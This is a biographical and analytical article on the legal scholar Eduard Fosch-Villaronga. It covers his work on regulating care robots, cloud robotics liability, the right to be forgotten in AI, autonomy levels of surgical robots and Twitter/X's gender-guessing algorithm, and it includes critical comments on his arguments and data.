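# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga: his career in robot and AI law, from Barcelona to Leiden's eLaw Center

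## Legal education and the joint doctorate on personal care robots

Eduard Fosch-Villaronga is a Catalan legal scholar who works on the regulation of robots and artificial intelligence, chiefly in healthcare. He is an associate professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands, where he directs research at eLaw, the law school's center for digital technologies.

Fosch-Villaronga's Leiden University staff page, *Eduard Fosch Villaronga*, lists a bachelor's degree in law (LL.B.) from the Autonomous University of Barcelona (2011), a master's in law (LL.M.) from the University of Toulouse (2012), and an undated MA from the Autonomous University of Madrid. His author profile on the robotics news site Robohub, *Eduard Fosch-Villaronga*, lists a double LL.M. in European law at Toulouse and gives information technology law as his subject at Madrid. He also qualified as a lawyer in Spain. A doctoral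 program accepted him in May 2013, when he was a junior consultant at Auren, a consulting firm in Barcelona.

### The joint doctorate

The program was the Erasmus Mundus Joint Doctorate in Law, Science and Technology, an EU-funded degree whose candidates studied in several countries. The University of Bologna coordinated it. Its partners were the University of Turin, the Autonomous University of Barcelona, Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania and Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Candidates started in Bologna and returned there every six months.

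Fosch-Villaronga recounts his route through the doctorate in the acknowledgments of his thesis, *Towards a Legal and Ethical Framework for Personal Care Robots* (2017). He went from Bologna to Turin, Mykolas Romeris University, a center for ethics and law in the life sciences at Leibniz University Hannover, and back to Barcelona for five months. He then went to Pittsburgh, where he divided his time between the University of Pittsburgh School of Law and Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. He also made shorter visits to people who build robots: a summer at Tufts University in Massachusetts, a stay in February 2016 with an exoskeleton group at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, and a visit to Adele Robots, a company in Asturias, Spain. He had no course on law and robots during the doctorate, so he applied to a four-session study group at Harvard, which had more than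 100 applicants for 25 places.

Fosch Villaronga deposited the thesis for his joint doctorate both at the Autonomous University of Barcelona and in Bologna. Antoni Roig Batalla, whom he had known since his master's studies, supervised it in Barcelona, with the roboticist Jordi Albó Canals as co-supervisor. Fosch Villaronga defended it on 28 June 2017. The examiners were Lina Sors Emilsson, a neuroscientist; Christopher Millard, who later became his co-author; and Aleksandar Rodić, a robot builder from Belgrade.

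### The problem and the standard

People who build robots may not know which rules apply to their product, or even whether they are legally responsible for it. Fosch Villaronga encountered this problem in 2014 at a summer school on medical and service robots in Lausanne, which, by his account, no legal scholar had attended before. The engineers pointed out that no legislation or guidelines covered care robots. One speaker presented a 2012 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, in which 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from the care of children, elderly people and disabled people.

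Legal scholars had begun to write about robots by then, but mostly about robots in general, so an engineer working on a particular machine could not tell how their debates applied to it. RoboLaw, an EU research project that ran from 2012 to 2014, did examine care robots, but Fosch-Villaronga objects that it never went into the precise types or their technical features. A maker who runs into a legal obstacle must change the robot, negotiate with the regulator to change the rule, or carry on and risk breaking the law.

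The closest thing to a set of rules for personal care robots was ISO 13482, a voluntary safety standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in February 2014. It defines these robots as service robots that directly improve people's quality of life, and it excludes medical applications, toys, industrial and military robots, robots that fly or travel on water, and anything faster than 20 km/h. It covers physical hazards but not the surveillance of patients, the misuse of their data or the loss of jobs.

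He took his three robot types from this standard. A person carrier transports someone to an intended destination. A physical assistant supplements or augments a person's abilities, and may be fastened to the body, like an exoskeleton, or not, like a powered walking aid. A mobile servant moves around and interacts with people to do tasks such as handing over objects or exchanging information. A robot's classification can also depend on how it is used. An exoskeleton that helps someone walk at home is a personal care robot, but the same exoskeleton in a rehabilitation clinic is a medical device, which is subject to different legislation and gives its maker different obligations.

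### The care robot impact assessment

He borrowed his answer from data protection law, where organizations already use privacy impact assessments to find and reduce the risks of a new system before it does harm. Other researchers had extended the method to surveillance. A care robot can invade someone's privacy, injure a bystander and put a nurse out of work, and assessing each kind of harm separately would give an incomplete view of the risks. Fosch Villaronga therefore proposed a single instrument, the Care Robot Impact Assessment, which builds on the general risk management standard ISO 31000 and has four steps.

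1. Explain the context: what the robot is for, what kind of institution will use it, and which networks or cloud services it depends on.
2. Describe the robot: its hardware and software, how it interacts with people, how autonomous it is, and who is in charge of it.
3. Identify risk scenarios under eight headings: safety, consumer robotics, liability, user rights, autonomy, dignity, ethics and justice.
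4. Mitigate each risk by avoiding it, reducing it, transferring it (to an insurer, for instance) or accepting it. The thesis concentrates on reduction.

He expects developers to handle the context and the description on their own, since they know both. Identifying risks takes legal and ethical knowledge that they usually lack. He relies on engineers again for mitigation, because they often have simpler remedies than lawyers do, such as taking the camera off a drone.

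Roboticists objected that this would slow innovation. Fosch-Villaronga replied by comparing robots to organic food, which follows stricter rules and still sells more every year, and he imagined a "robot seal" for machines that pass. The comparison is weak because producers choose organic certification in the hope of a higher price, and he offers no evidence that hospitals or patients would pay more for a robot with a seal.

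### A passenger carrier in a nursing home

Fosch Villaronga applies the method to a wheeled passenger carrier. For the context, he invents a nursing home, Queen Charlotte, with 270 beds, 210 of them belonging to residents who could use a carrier. The carriers collect residents for meals at 7 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., so nurses don't have to push wheelchairs to the dining room. The opening description gives a fleet of 50 carriers, but the number is 25 a few pages later. He had seen something similar at a hospital in Asturias, where automated vehicles delivered food and medicines along corridors and in elevators that nobody else used. Queen Charlotte is an older building, so people and machines share the elevators. Residents may also take the carriers outside, where the surroundings are much harder to predict.

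For the description, he assembles a machine called i-Resyone from a Toyota prototype, the hospital vehicles and Resyone, a Panasonic bed that turns into a wheelchair. It has one seat, two joysticks, cameras and laser sensors. It drives itself indoors and shares control with the rider outdoors. It reaches 6 km/h in walking mode and 30 km/h in cruising mode, and it can flatten into a bed.

Fosch-Villaronga set out to assess the lightest class of carrier in ISO 13482, which is slow, stays indoors and has a standing passenger. The i-Resyone does not fit this class because it has a seat, goes outdoors and exceeds 20 km/h, the speed above which the standard does not apply at all. He notes that some real carriers exceed this limit and that a rigid reading would leave them under-regulated, but he does not present the i-Resyone as one of them.

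Each risk heading then has a short story, nearly always about a resident named Anna, and a list of controls. The table shows a selection.

| Heading | What goes wrong | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The carrier stops outdoors in front of a garage and Anna cannot move it; later she falls into an open sewer | Sensors for holes and stairs; a way to call for help |
| Consumer robotics | The carrier breaks down and turns out to meet the safety requirements for robot butlers only | Compliance according to what the robot can do, under several standards if it changes form |
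| Liability | The carrier runs over a visiting child | Testing zones before any harm; black boxes to explain it afterwards |
| User rights | The system collects data on outdoor rides, which reveal residents' habits | A clear purpose for the data; the right to transfer it to a new carrier |
| Autonomy | Anna has other plans, but the carrier takes her back to the home | A say for the user even in autonomous mode |
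| Dignity | Staff save time, and Anna sees less and less of them | Design that promotes contact between people |
| Ethics | Anna tries to end her life with the carrier, which prevents it and alerts the home | A decision on whether safety or free will prevails |
| Justice | Only people or homes with enough money get carriers | Low-cost technology; grants for those in need |

The controls are uneven. Those for safety are close to engineering specifications. The one for ethics hands the question back to the designer.

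Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that becomes a wheelchair, was the first robot certified under ISO 13482, and it was certified as a mobile servant. Fosch Villaronga argues that it carries people, and that the assessors would therefore have skipped the hazards the standard reserves for carriers, such as tipping over while someone gets on or off. He had no access to Panasonic's risk assessment, so he infers this gap from the category alone. He also ran his imaginary carrier through the Regulatory Robot, an online questionnaire with which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission helps companies find the rules for their products. The questions covered whether the carrier was a children's product, a piece of clothing, an art material or a household appliance like a hairdryer, and the final report gave no help with this kind of machine. Although this is a single trial, it directly tests his starting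 claim that a maker could look for the rules in the obvious place and not find them.

### Who pays for the accident in the garden

In the liability story, Anna is riding to the garden when she runs over a child visiting a grandmother. The child's mother sues Anna. Anna says the nursing home is responsible, the home says the carrier was working autonomously, and the manufacturer says its responsibility ended with the warranty.

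To Fosch Villaronga, carriers on a closed circuit, like the driverless pods of Masdar City in the United Arab Emirates, seem to need no new law because the EU's 1985 product liability directive can cover them. Difficulties arise when a carrier moves among people in places nobody has prepared for it, and when rider and machine share control.

Under the directive, producers are not liable for a defect if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed it when they put the product into circulation. This defense narrows as technology improves. Google was already making detailed street maps for its self-driving cars, and Fosch-Villaronga suggests that a company whose carriers drive themselves through streets should take such technology into account. A maker that has clearly limited the carrier to indoor use might not be liable if a rider takes it outside and falls into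 a manhole.

Shared control complicates this further. He cites research in which users of intelligent wheelchairs felt safer when they drove themselves. This gives makers a good reason to leave riders some control, but sharing control makes it harder to say who caused an accident. He reads the European Parliament's proposals on robots as a call for strict liability, under which the maker pays without proof of fault, and he criticizes them for ignoring shared control. He thinks makers should remain responsible for what they create but might not be legally liable in some cases where control is shared. The proposals are less settled than his criticism implies, because the resolution he quotes in his conclusions leaves the European Commission to choose between strict liability and a risk management approach.

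His practical proposals are mostly about evidence. A black box would record the ride, though the law would have to specify who may open it and whether courts accept it as evidence. Riders might have to pass a driving test. He also suggests a counterpart to Incoterms, the standard trade terms that define each party's responsibilities in a sale. The robot version would state who had taken part in developing the machine and which of its behaviors were autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely operated. He knew of no literature on the idea. The carrier section reaches no verdict on the garden accident. With such records, a court would know much more about who was steering, but it would still need a rule for dividing liability.

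### The limits he acknowledges

Fosch Villaronga assessed one model of each robot type and says openly that he chose them largely because he had met their makers. The carrier draws on work by his co-supervisor, Albó Canals, and the mobile servant is a robot that one of his examiners, Rodić, had presented. These contacts gave him technical detail that few lawyers had at the time, but cases chosen this way cannot support claims about care robots as a whole.

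He also concedes the usual objections that working upward from single cases takes a lot of time, can miss legal issues, and can break a common problem into fragments. He accepts these drawbacks because makers need more than general principles to know what to change, and because he does not think a shortage of time excuses a risk to users. He tested the framework conceptually, by trying it at Adele Robots, Tufts and EPFL and presenting it at a conference. Such trials can show that engineers understand the steps, but finding out whether the framework makes robots safer or their makers more compliant would require a comparison with robots that have not gone through it.

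Another limit is that legislators learn nothing from a completed assessment, even when it exposes a gap in the rules. The assessment shows that one maker has complied and is then filed away. Fosch-Villaronga suggested that some mechanism might collect the findings from these assessments and feed them into policy. He thought regulators would reconsider the rules only once they had quantitative data.

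### The Routledge book

*Robots, Healthcare, and the Law*, which Fosch-Villaronga published in 2019, brought the subject to a wider readership. Its publisher, Routledge, bills it as the first book to compile the legal and regulatory aspects of personal care robots. It repeats the thesis's central argument that research on law and robotics relies on principles too abstract for personal care, and that impact assessments can bridge the gap between a principle and a particular machine. The method, now under the broader name of Robot Impact Assessment, has its own chapter and an appendix on how to carry it out. The book also returns to the wheeled passenger carrier.

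In the thesis, he discussed one robot at a time and repeated the same eight headings for each. The book instead has chapters on safety, consumer robotics, privacy and dignity, and discusses different machines within them. Autonomy, ethics and justice no longer have their own chapters. The chapter on the legal framework now covers artificial intelligence as well as robots, and transparency is among the book's themes.

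Fosch-Villaronga also covers a wider range of machines, including social robots for therapy and physical assistants for rehabilitation, which are medical uses that ISO 13482 excludes. One chapter covers liability, responsibility and accountability together. In the thesis, accountability had meant a maker's ability to show, through an impact assessment, that a robot complies with the law.

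## Postdoctoral work at Twente and Queen Mary, 2016 to 2018

Fosch-Villaronga started his first postdoctoral job eight months before he defended his thesis. By his own account, he worked at the University of Twente in Enschede, the Netherlands, from October 2016 to September 2017. He moved to Queen Mary University of London in October 2017 for another one-year post.

In a 2020 Leiden University interview, *Leiden has a special atmosphere, almost like a family*, Fosch-Villaronga says he arrived in Enschede in October 2018, but the year must be a mistake. He signed an article as a Twente postdoc in August 2017, and his *Short Biography* lists Twente under 2017 and Queen Mary under 2018. He also says in the interview that coming to Enschede gave him an extra reason to apply for the fellowship that took him to Leiden. That fellowship began in January 2019, so he could hardly have arrived in October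 2018 and then applied.

### Twente: a route from the robot back to the rules

Twente's law, governance and technology group paid for the post, and the university's Tech4People program also supported the research. The senior colleague was Michiel Heldeweg, the professor of law, governance and technology. Fosch-Villaronga gives the project's title on his Robohub profile as "Exploring RegTech-modes in responsible development & use of robotics" (RegTech is short for regulatory technology).

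The thesis had not solved the problem that an impact assessment could expose a gap in the rules, but legislators would never hear about it. Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg outlined a solution in *HRI and the future of law* (2017), a two-page paper for a conference on human-robot interaction in Vienna. They wanted a regulatory instrument that would change as robots changed. It would protect users from more than technical hazards, show roboticists which rules to consider at each stage of a robot's life cycle, and close the gaps that fast technical progress creates in the law.

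They published the full version in 2018 as *"Regulation, I Presume?" Said the Robot*. They argue that robot governance lacks a "backstep mechanism", a way for experience with a robot to get back to the people who write the rules. Developers and regulators communicate only informally, so much of what they learn goes to waste.

In a companion chapter, the two authors cite DustCart, a robot that collected garbage door to door in a trial in the small Italian town of Peccioli. Three of its developers also wrote an article called *Do Service Robots Need a Driving License?* The question is one for traffic lawmakers, but the developers published the article in a robotics magazine, which few legislators would read.

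The process that Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg propose runs in a loop:

1. Before release, the maker carries out a robot impact assessment, as in the thesis.
2. The maker tests the robot in a simulation or a living lab, where people use it in realistic conditions. The tests produce data about its risks.
3. The findings go into a shared data repository.
4. Legislators, when they evaluate how an existing law has worked, use the repository to see where it fits real robots badly.
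5. They revise the law. The new version serves as a temporary benchmark for the next robots, whose makers start again at the first step.

The proposal connects two familiar instruments, impact assessments and evaluations of existing laws. For example, the passenger carrier from the thesis was too fast for ISO 13482 to cover. A single assessment with that finding would be anecdotal, but if a dozen makers deposited the same finding, along with test data on falls and collisions at higher speeds, the people revising the rules would have a reason to change the speed limit and some evidence about where to set it.

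### Who would fill the repository

The loop works only if makers share what they know. In London, Fosch-Villaronga returned to the relation between industry and lawmakers, with Angelo Golia of the University of Salerno. In *Robots, standards and the law*, Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019) observe that producers of new technologies are normally the only ones with the know-how to write a technical standard. Producers would also have most of the data for a repository, and good reasons to keep it to themselves. An honest impact assessment lists the ways a robot can hurt people. A maker that shares it may help competitors and give an injured user evidence that the maker knew of the danger.

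Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg favor a formal procedure for communication between developers and regulators. They warn that creating a coordinating agency without one risks being seriously ineffective. The warning was timely because the European Parliament had called for an EU agency for robotics and AI in February 2017. With a formal procedure, makers would know what to report and to whom, but the procedure would not give them a reason to report anything embarrassing unless the law made reporting compulsory or protected those who reported.

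The article with Golia suggests where such a reason might come from. Companies follow voluntary standards because compliance gives them credibility with consumers, makes it cheaper to work with other firms, and is often a condition for entering a market or bidding for public contracts. Similarly, a public hospital could refuse to buy a robot whose maker had not deposited its test results.

Somebody would also have to pay for running the repository, checking the entries and making them comparable. If manufacturers paid, the repository might have the same weakness that Fosch Villaronga and Golia find in private standards. Companies can afford to keep attending the meetings where standards are developed, while consumer associations, human rights groups and the governments of developing countries often cannot. Public funding would avoid this, but legislatures would have to provide it before the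 repository had proved useful.

In 2018 the process was still a theoretical model. Fosch-Villaronga later tried parts of it at Leiden, as reported in *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023).

### The right to be forgotten

In August 2017 he signed an article on data protection, written with Peter Kieseberg, a researcher at SBA Research in Vienna, and Tiffany Li, a scholar affiliated with Princeton University. *Humans Forget, Machines Remember* (Fosch Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li, 2018) examines whether AI systems can comply with the right to be forgotten, which lets people have their personal data erased.

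The right to be forgotten became prominent in 2014, when the European Court of Justice ruled for a Spanish man who wanted Google to remove links about the auction of his repossessed home. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then allowed people to demand erasure of their data when, for instance, they withdraw their consent or the data are no longer necessary. Companies that break the regulation risk fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of annual revenue, but it does not define "erasure".

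Erasing a record from a database could mean several things. The paper's example is MySQL, a widely used database program that stores records in a chain, with each record pointing to the next. When someone deletes a record, MySQL redirects the pointers so that searches skip it, and adds its space to a list of free spaces. The content stays on the disk until a new record overwrites it, which can take a long time because databases often append new data instead of looking for free space. Copies may also survive in logs, backups and duplicate databases kept for crash recovery. A company that receives an erasure request might therefore remove the record from the search index, overwrite it on the disk, clear it from logs and backups as well, or try to remove every internal trace. Overwriting entries in the transaction log, which records every change, could break the database.

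The paper has less evidence about machine learning, and relies on experiments that Kieseberg and others published in 2016. Removing single records from the training data had no large effect on the results of common classification algorithms. But the experimenters chose those records at random, whereas people who ask for erasure may have something in common. Anonymizing the data did much more damage. The experimenters used k-anonymity, which blurs the details until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The results suffered significantly even when k was only 3 or 4, and became practically worthless at higher values.

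These experiments measure how much a model's owner loses when data is erased or anonymized. They don't show whether a model that has already learned from someone's data still contains that data. The authors conclude that it may be impossible for AI to truly forget, but their detailed evidence for this comes from databases.

Their remedies begin with collecting less data. The Dutch data regulator had advised organizations to cover the photo and the citizen number when they copy an identity document, and many companies now use a template that does this. Their other suggestions include keeping different types of data apart so that nobody can recombine them to identify a person, and having binding law and more specific technical standards work together. They expect little from rewriting the GDPR, which would take years.

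Later work has examined the trained model itself. In *The AI right to unlearn*, Kolpakov explains that a large language model has no record to delete because it stores what it has learned as statistical associations spread across the whole system. Researchers in machine unlearning are trying to make models forget specific data without retraining them from scratch. Genetic data are an especially hard case, according to Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026), because a model trained on one person's genome may also help identify that person's relatives.

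In September 2024, California became the first US state to try to extend deletion rights to AI systems that can output personal information, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*. The article warns that developers may refuse requests by appealing to the public interest or freedom of expression, even with an effective method of erasure.

### Queen Mary: robots that depend on the cloud

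Microsoft paid for the London post through the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, a collaboration between Queen Mary's Cloud Legal Project and the Computer Laboratory at the University of Cambridge. The article with Golia includes an acknowledgment of Microsoft's "generous financial support" and a statement that the author alone is responsible for the views. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in how the law divides responsibility between cloud providers and everyone else.

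His senior colleague was Christopher Millard, one of his thesis examiners. According to his profile at CPDP, a privacy and data protection conference, Millard is professor of privacy and information law at Queen Mary, where he heads the Cloud Legal Project, and senior counsel at the law firm Bristows.

Cloud robots leave part of their data storage, processing or control to remote computers. A robot might send a recording of someone's speech to a data center and receive an instruction in return. In *Cloud Robotics Law and Regulation*, Fosch Villaronga and Millard point out that legal scholars who wrote about robots had largely ignored the processing behind the machine, while those who wrote about the cloud had rarely considered people interacting with a machine. They examine several combinations of companies, devices and cloud services under European law to identify the problems policymakers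 need to deal with. Queen Mary University of London released the article as a working paper in December 2018, and a robotics journal published it in 2019.

A simplified case shows why these combinations are difficult. Suppose a robot helps a nursing home resident stand up and obeys spoken commands, which a cloud provider's computers interpret. One evening the service fails for a few minutes. Although nothing in the robot has broken, it keeps moving when the resident says "stop", and she falls.

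The maker probably bears the most responsibility, because it let a safety command depend on an internet connection. It could have built the robot to recognize "stop" by itself, or to stop safely whenever it lost contact. The provider's service failed, but the provider may have sold the maker a general speech service without knowing that anyone's balance would depend on it. Its contract with the maker may also limit its liability for an interruption, and the resident has no contract with the provider.

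The nursing home, as the operator, runs the wireless network and decides whether a nurse stays nearby. It would bear more of the responsibility if its own network had failed, or if the maker had told staff not to leave residents alone with the robot. The resident controls very little and probably cannot tell whether the robot is online, so it would be hard to blame her unless she had ignored a warning she understood.

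The black box that Fosch-Villaronga proposed in his thesis would solve only part of the problem of proof. It would record that the robot sent a request and received no answer, but the reason would be in the provider's logs. If the resident wanted her voice recordings erased, she might also have to pursue copies held by the maker, the home and the provider, including any in the provider's backups.

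The 1985 product liability directive dealt with physical goods and left the status of remote services unclear. In 2024 the EU adopted a replacement, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, as well as digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Under the new rules, the resident could claim against the robot's maker, and possibly the service's provider, if a speech service that the maker had built into the robot was defective. She would still have to prove the defect, and a short outage may not be enough.

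Fosch-Villaronga also applied the subject to healthcare. *Cloud services for robotic nurses?*, which he wrote with Heike Felzmann and two others, discusses the ethical and legal concerns that arise when care depends on both a physical machine and a remote service. They presented the paper at a robotics conference in Madrid in October 2018. He still regarded the division of responsibility as unsettled in the 2020 interview with Leiden University, where he described the software developers, hardware developers and service providers behind a robot as a very complex ecosystem and asked "who is responsible for what?"

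## Appointments at Leiden's eLaw Center and the work with Bart Custers

Fosch-Villaronga moved to Leiden in January 2019 and still works there. eLaw is part of the university's law school and works on much more than robots. According to Leiden University's *eLaw publishes editorial for CLSR Special Issue on Law and Technology*, eLaw's June 2024 conference led to a journal issue on topics such as AI governance, disinformation, dark patterns (interfaces that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make) and remedies for harm from AI. Fosch-Villaronga wrote the editorial with four colleagues, including Bart Custers, professor of law and data science, and Simone van der Hof.

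In *Eduard Fosch, postdoc at Leiden Law School, studies the legal implications*, a Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities interview from his time as a fellow, Fosch-Villaronga calls eLaw one of very few centers in Europe that study new technologies across disciplines. The fellowship let him choose his own topic.

### From fellow to associate professor

He came to Leiden on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, an EU grant for postdoctoral researchers, which ran until December 2020. He studied the regulation of healthcare robots, partly with AiTech, a program at Delft University of Technology on keeping autonomous machines under meaningful human control. One result was *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021), a report he wrote with his research assistant, Hadassah Drukarch.

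In December 2020 eLaw promoted him to assistant professor. Leiden University's *Eduard Fosch-Villaronga becomes Assistant Professor at eLaw* lists three courses he would coordinate: Law and Artificial Intelligence, a pre-university course on robot law, and Digital Government, part of an advanced master's program.

Custers was eLaw's director of research when Fosch-Villaronga arrived. Fosch-Villaronga had taken over that post by November 2022, while still an assistant professor, but the exact date is unclear. His Leiden staff page gives 2021–2022 as the dates of his assistant professorship, so he probably became associate professor around the beginning of 2023. In 2026 Leiden University still listed him as associate professor and head of research.

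In Leiden University's November 2022 announcement, *Eduard Fosch-Villaronga awarded ERC Starting Grant*, he thanked Custers and van der Hof, who he said "have believed in me since day one" and allowed him to flourish as a young researcher. He had lived, studied and worked in eight countries in nine years, often on temporary contracts, and was especially grateful for the stability the grant gave him.

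### Who answers for a robot in the operating room

In Fosch-Villaronga's thesis, the accident in the garden was hard to judge because the rider and the machine shared control. Surgery raises the same problem because it involves a surgeon, a support team, a hospital and a manufacturer. He studied the surgical case with Custers, Drukarch and Pranav Khanna, an eLaw alumnus.

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and other roboticists proposed a scale of autonomy for all medical robots, from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). *A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to surgery, because a robot that extends a surgeon's abilities involves people differently from one that keeps a patient company. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) then matched the levels to three ways of controlling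 a robot. The table adds level 5, which no commercial robot has reached.

| Level | Control | What the surgeon does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no autonomy) and 1 (robot assistance) | Shared | Operates while the robot steadies the instrument and pushes back near fragile tissue | Yomi, a dental robot |
| 2 (task autonomy) | Remote | Moves the robot's arms from a console | da Vinci, ZEUS |
| 3 (conditional autonomy) and 4 (high autonomy) | Supervisory | Chooses or approves a plan, then watches the robot carry it out | PROBOT, ROBODOC |
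| 5 (full autonomy) | Robot alone | Leaves the whole operation to the robot | None |

The scheme ranks a remotely controlled robot above one that resists the surgeon's hand, which is odd because, by their own description, the remotely controlled robot has no autonomous elements. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, assign level 1 to every robot that the surgeon continuously controls.

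The 2021 article also states that most surgical robots are at level 3, which is wrong, at least for the United States. Lee and colleagues examined 49 surgical robots that the Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023 and placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The 2022 article is closer to these figures, since it describes most robotic surgery as shared or remotely controlled.

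Even specialists disagree about which autonomy level a surgical robot belongs to. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, classifies robotic bone milling as level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do. In their 2021 report, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch recommend universal standards for autonomy levels to make it clearer who is responsible. If responsibility depended on the level, a manufacturer would have reason to argue for a low level and a surgeon for a high one, and courts would need a reliable way to decide between them.

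The Leiden group disagrees with Yang and his co-authors, who had written that human oversight decreases as robots become more autonomous. The group argues that oversight increases, because the surgeon does less of the cutting and supervises the robot instead. Support staff also remain essential to position the patient, place the sensors and configure the robot.

This disagreement is partly about the word "oversight", which the Leiden group uses narrowly to mean supervising someone's work. Their argument would not extend to level 5 autonomy, which *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, defines as surgery entirely without human involvement, because nobody would be supervising. But the group is right that with the robots that exist, people still make decisions that can injure a patient. They stress this because they do not want anyone to shift responsibility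 onto the machine.

The law has two main categories for such injuries. If a piece of the robot breaks off and falls into the patient, the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. If the surgeon uses the robot incorrectly, the patient may have a malpractice claim. Greater autonomy makes the two harder to separate. A robot may cut in the wrong place because a nurse positioned the patient badly, or a surgeon may cause an injury while following a path the robot selected.

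Incident statistics do not settle whether device faults or human mistakes cause the harm in robotic surgery. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite a study of FDA data from 2000 to 2013 in which nearly 62% of injuries in robotic surgery involved a device malfunction, while 7.1% of the problems were operator errors and 6.3% came from improper patient positioning. They also cite a finding that incorrect configuration and settings account for nearly 43% of equipment failures in surgery. Some recorded malfunctions may therefore have started with a human mistake.

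In their hardest case, a robot stalls without directly hurting anyone, but the surgeon, who has little experience of taking over, loses time and injures the patient. The patient could sue the surgeon, who could reply that the manufacturer's training was inadequate. The EU had no separate license or training standard for robotic surgeons, so a court would have no benchmark for how much training was enough. The group therefore wants a common curriculum that covers positioning the patient and setting up the robot, and includes practice on simulators and living tissue.

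Two of their other remedies come from his thesis. The robot impact assessment now has six steps instead of four, with new steps for identifying the relevant law and consulting the people involved. A hospital could use the results to explain the robot's technical risks to patients before they consent. The counterpart to Incoterms, now called Robo-terms, would cover every stage of robotic surgery. A hospital and a manufacturer could agree to Robo-terms, as buyers and sellers do with Incoterms, but the patient would not be a party. The terms could therefore help decide whether the hospital or the manufacturer finally pays, but they could not limit whom the patient may sue.

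The last remedy is a standard system for reporting adverse events, including near misses. The group criticizes MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device incidents, for not defining "adverse event" and for making reporting voluntary. The second criticism is only partly right, since US law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Near misses are the real gap, and hospitals, like the makers in his Twente proposal, may hesitate to report mistakes that could make them liable.

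### Algorithms that guess a user's gender

Custers had been writing about the effects of unreliable profiling since at least 2003. He and Fosch-Villaronga studied Twitter's practice of assigning a gender to users who had not given one. Twitter, now X, used the assigned gender to personalize the service and target advertising. Anyone with an account could check this.

Such systems learn from labeled examples. Other researchers trained one program on posts from an online bulletin board about AIDS, and it learned that women used words like "thank", "bless" and "scary" about twice as often as men, who preferred "accurate" and "important". The program can then guess a new writer's gender, but it will tend to be wrong about people who don't write like the average man or woman. If its only labels are male and female, it will always be wrong about someone who is neither.

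In *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues suspected that Twitter labeled gay men as female more often than it did straight men. They posted a short survey on Twitter in May 2020, explained how users could find the gender Twitter had assigned them in their account settings, and asked whether it was correct. They received 109 answers in four days.

A larger study followed as part of Gendering Algorithms, a pilot project that Fosch-Villaronga led with Tessa Verhoef, a Leiden researcher in computation and creativity. According to LAIDEN's *Gendering Algorithms*, a page on his research website, the university paid for the project with a seed grant. In November 2023 the researchers surveyed X users through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues,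 2025) reports the results. After removing incomplete and duplicate entries, the researchers had 1,553 valid responses, although the paper's abstract gives 1,523. The error rates come from only the roughly 720 respondents who had not specified a gender when they registered.

| Share with the wrong gender | 2020 pilot | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 19% | about 10% |
| Women | 18% | 13% |
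| Men | 16% | 7% |
| Straight | 13% | 5% |
| Not straight | 28% | 18% |
| Non-binary (2020) or not cisgender (2023) | 3 of 4 people | 40% |

The lower rates in 2023 do not show that the algorithm improved, because the two samples differ so much. The pilot reached people through the authors' own Twitter networks and overrepresented LGBTQ+ users. It also included 16 people who had told Twitter their gender, and 61% of respondents did not know whether they had, so the 19% is not strictly an error rate for Twitter's guesses.

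Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors considered their hypothesis about gay men confirmed, since Twitter had misgendered six of 24 gay men (25%) and two of 25 straight men (8%). But even if Twitter were equally likely to misgender both groups, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one such survey in seven. The pilot did show that Twitter's guesses were sometimes wrong, which was its stated purpose.

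The 2023 survey gives much stronger evidence and suggests a different explanation. When the researchers analyzed sex, sexual orientation and gender expression together, only gender expression still had a clear effect. Sexual orientation may therefore have mattered in the simpler comparisons mainly because people who are not straight are more likely to present themselves in ways that don't fit the categories "male" and "female". Some of the 40% also results from the system's design, because an algorithm that chooses between those two categories cannot be right about a non-binary person.

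The difference between women and men is less certain. X had misgendered 8% of respondents who identified as women and 4% of those who identified as men. This difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant under the stricter of the two corrections the researchers applied for running several tests at once.

The main purpose of the 2025 article was to find out how users felt. Of those who took a side, about three quarters disagreed that Twitter should assume their gender. Users whom X had misgendered had 37% lower odds of a more favorable answer to this question, and 68% lower odds when asked how they felt about being unable to remove their gender. Women were more critical of the guessing than men. Many people with the correct label said they were fine with it, while others were surprised that X assigned a gender at all. One user, who posted mostly about research and politics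 and was labeled "male", wondered whether X considered these male activities.

A survey at a single point in time cannot show that the wrong label caused the negative feelings. Three researchers also converted the free-text answers about removing gender into a seven-point scale without calculating how often they agreed. The questionnaire was in English, and 61% of respondents lived in Europe and 28% in Africa, so the percentages may not hold for X users in general.

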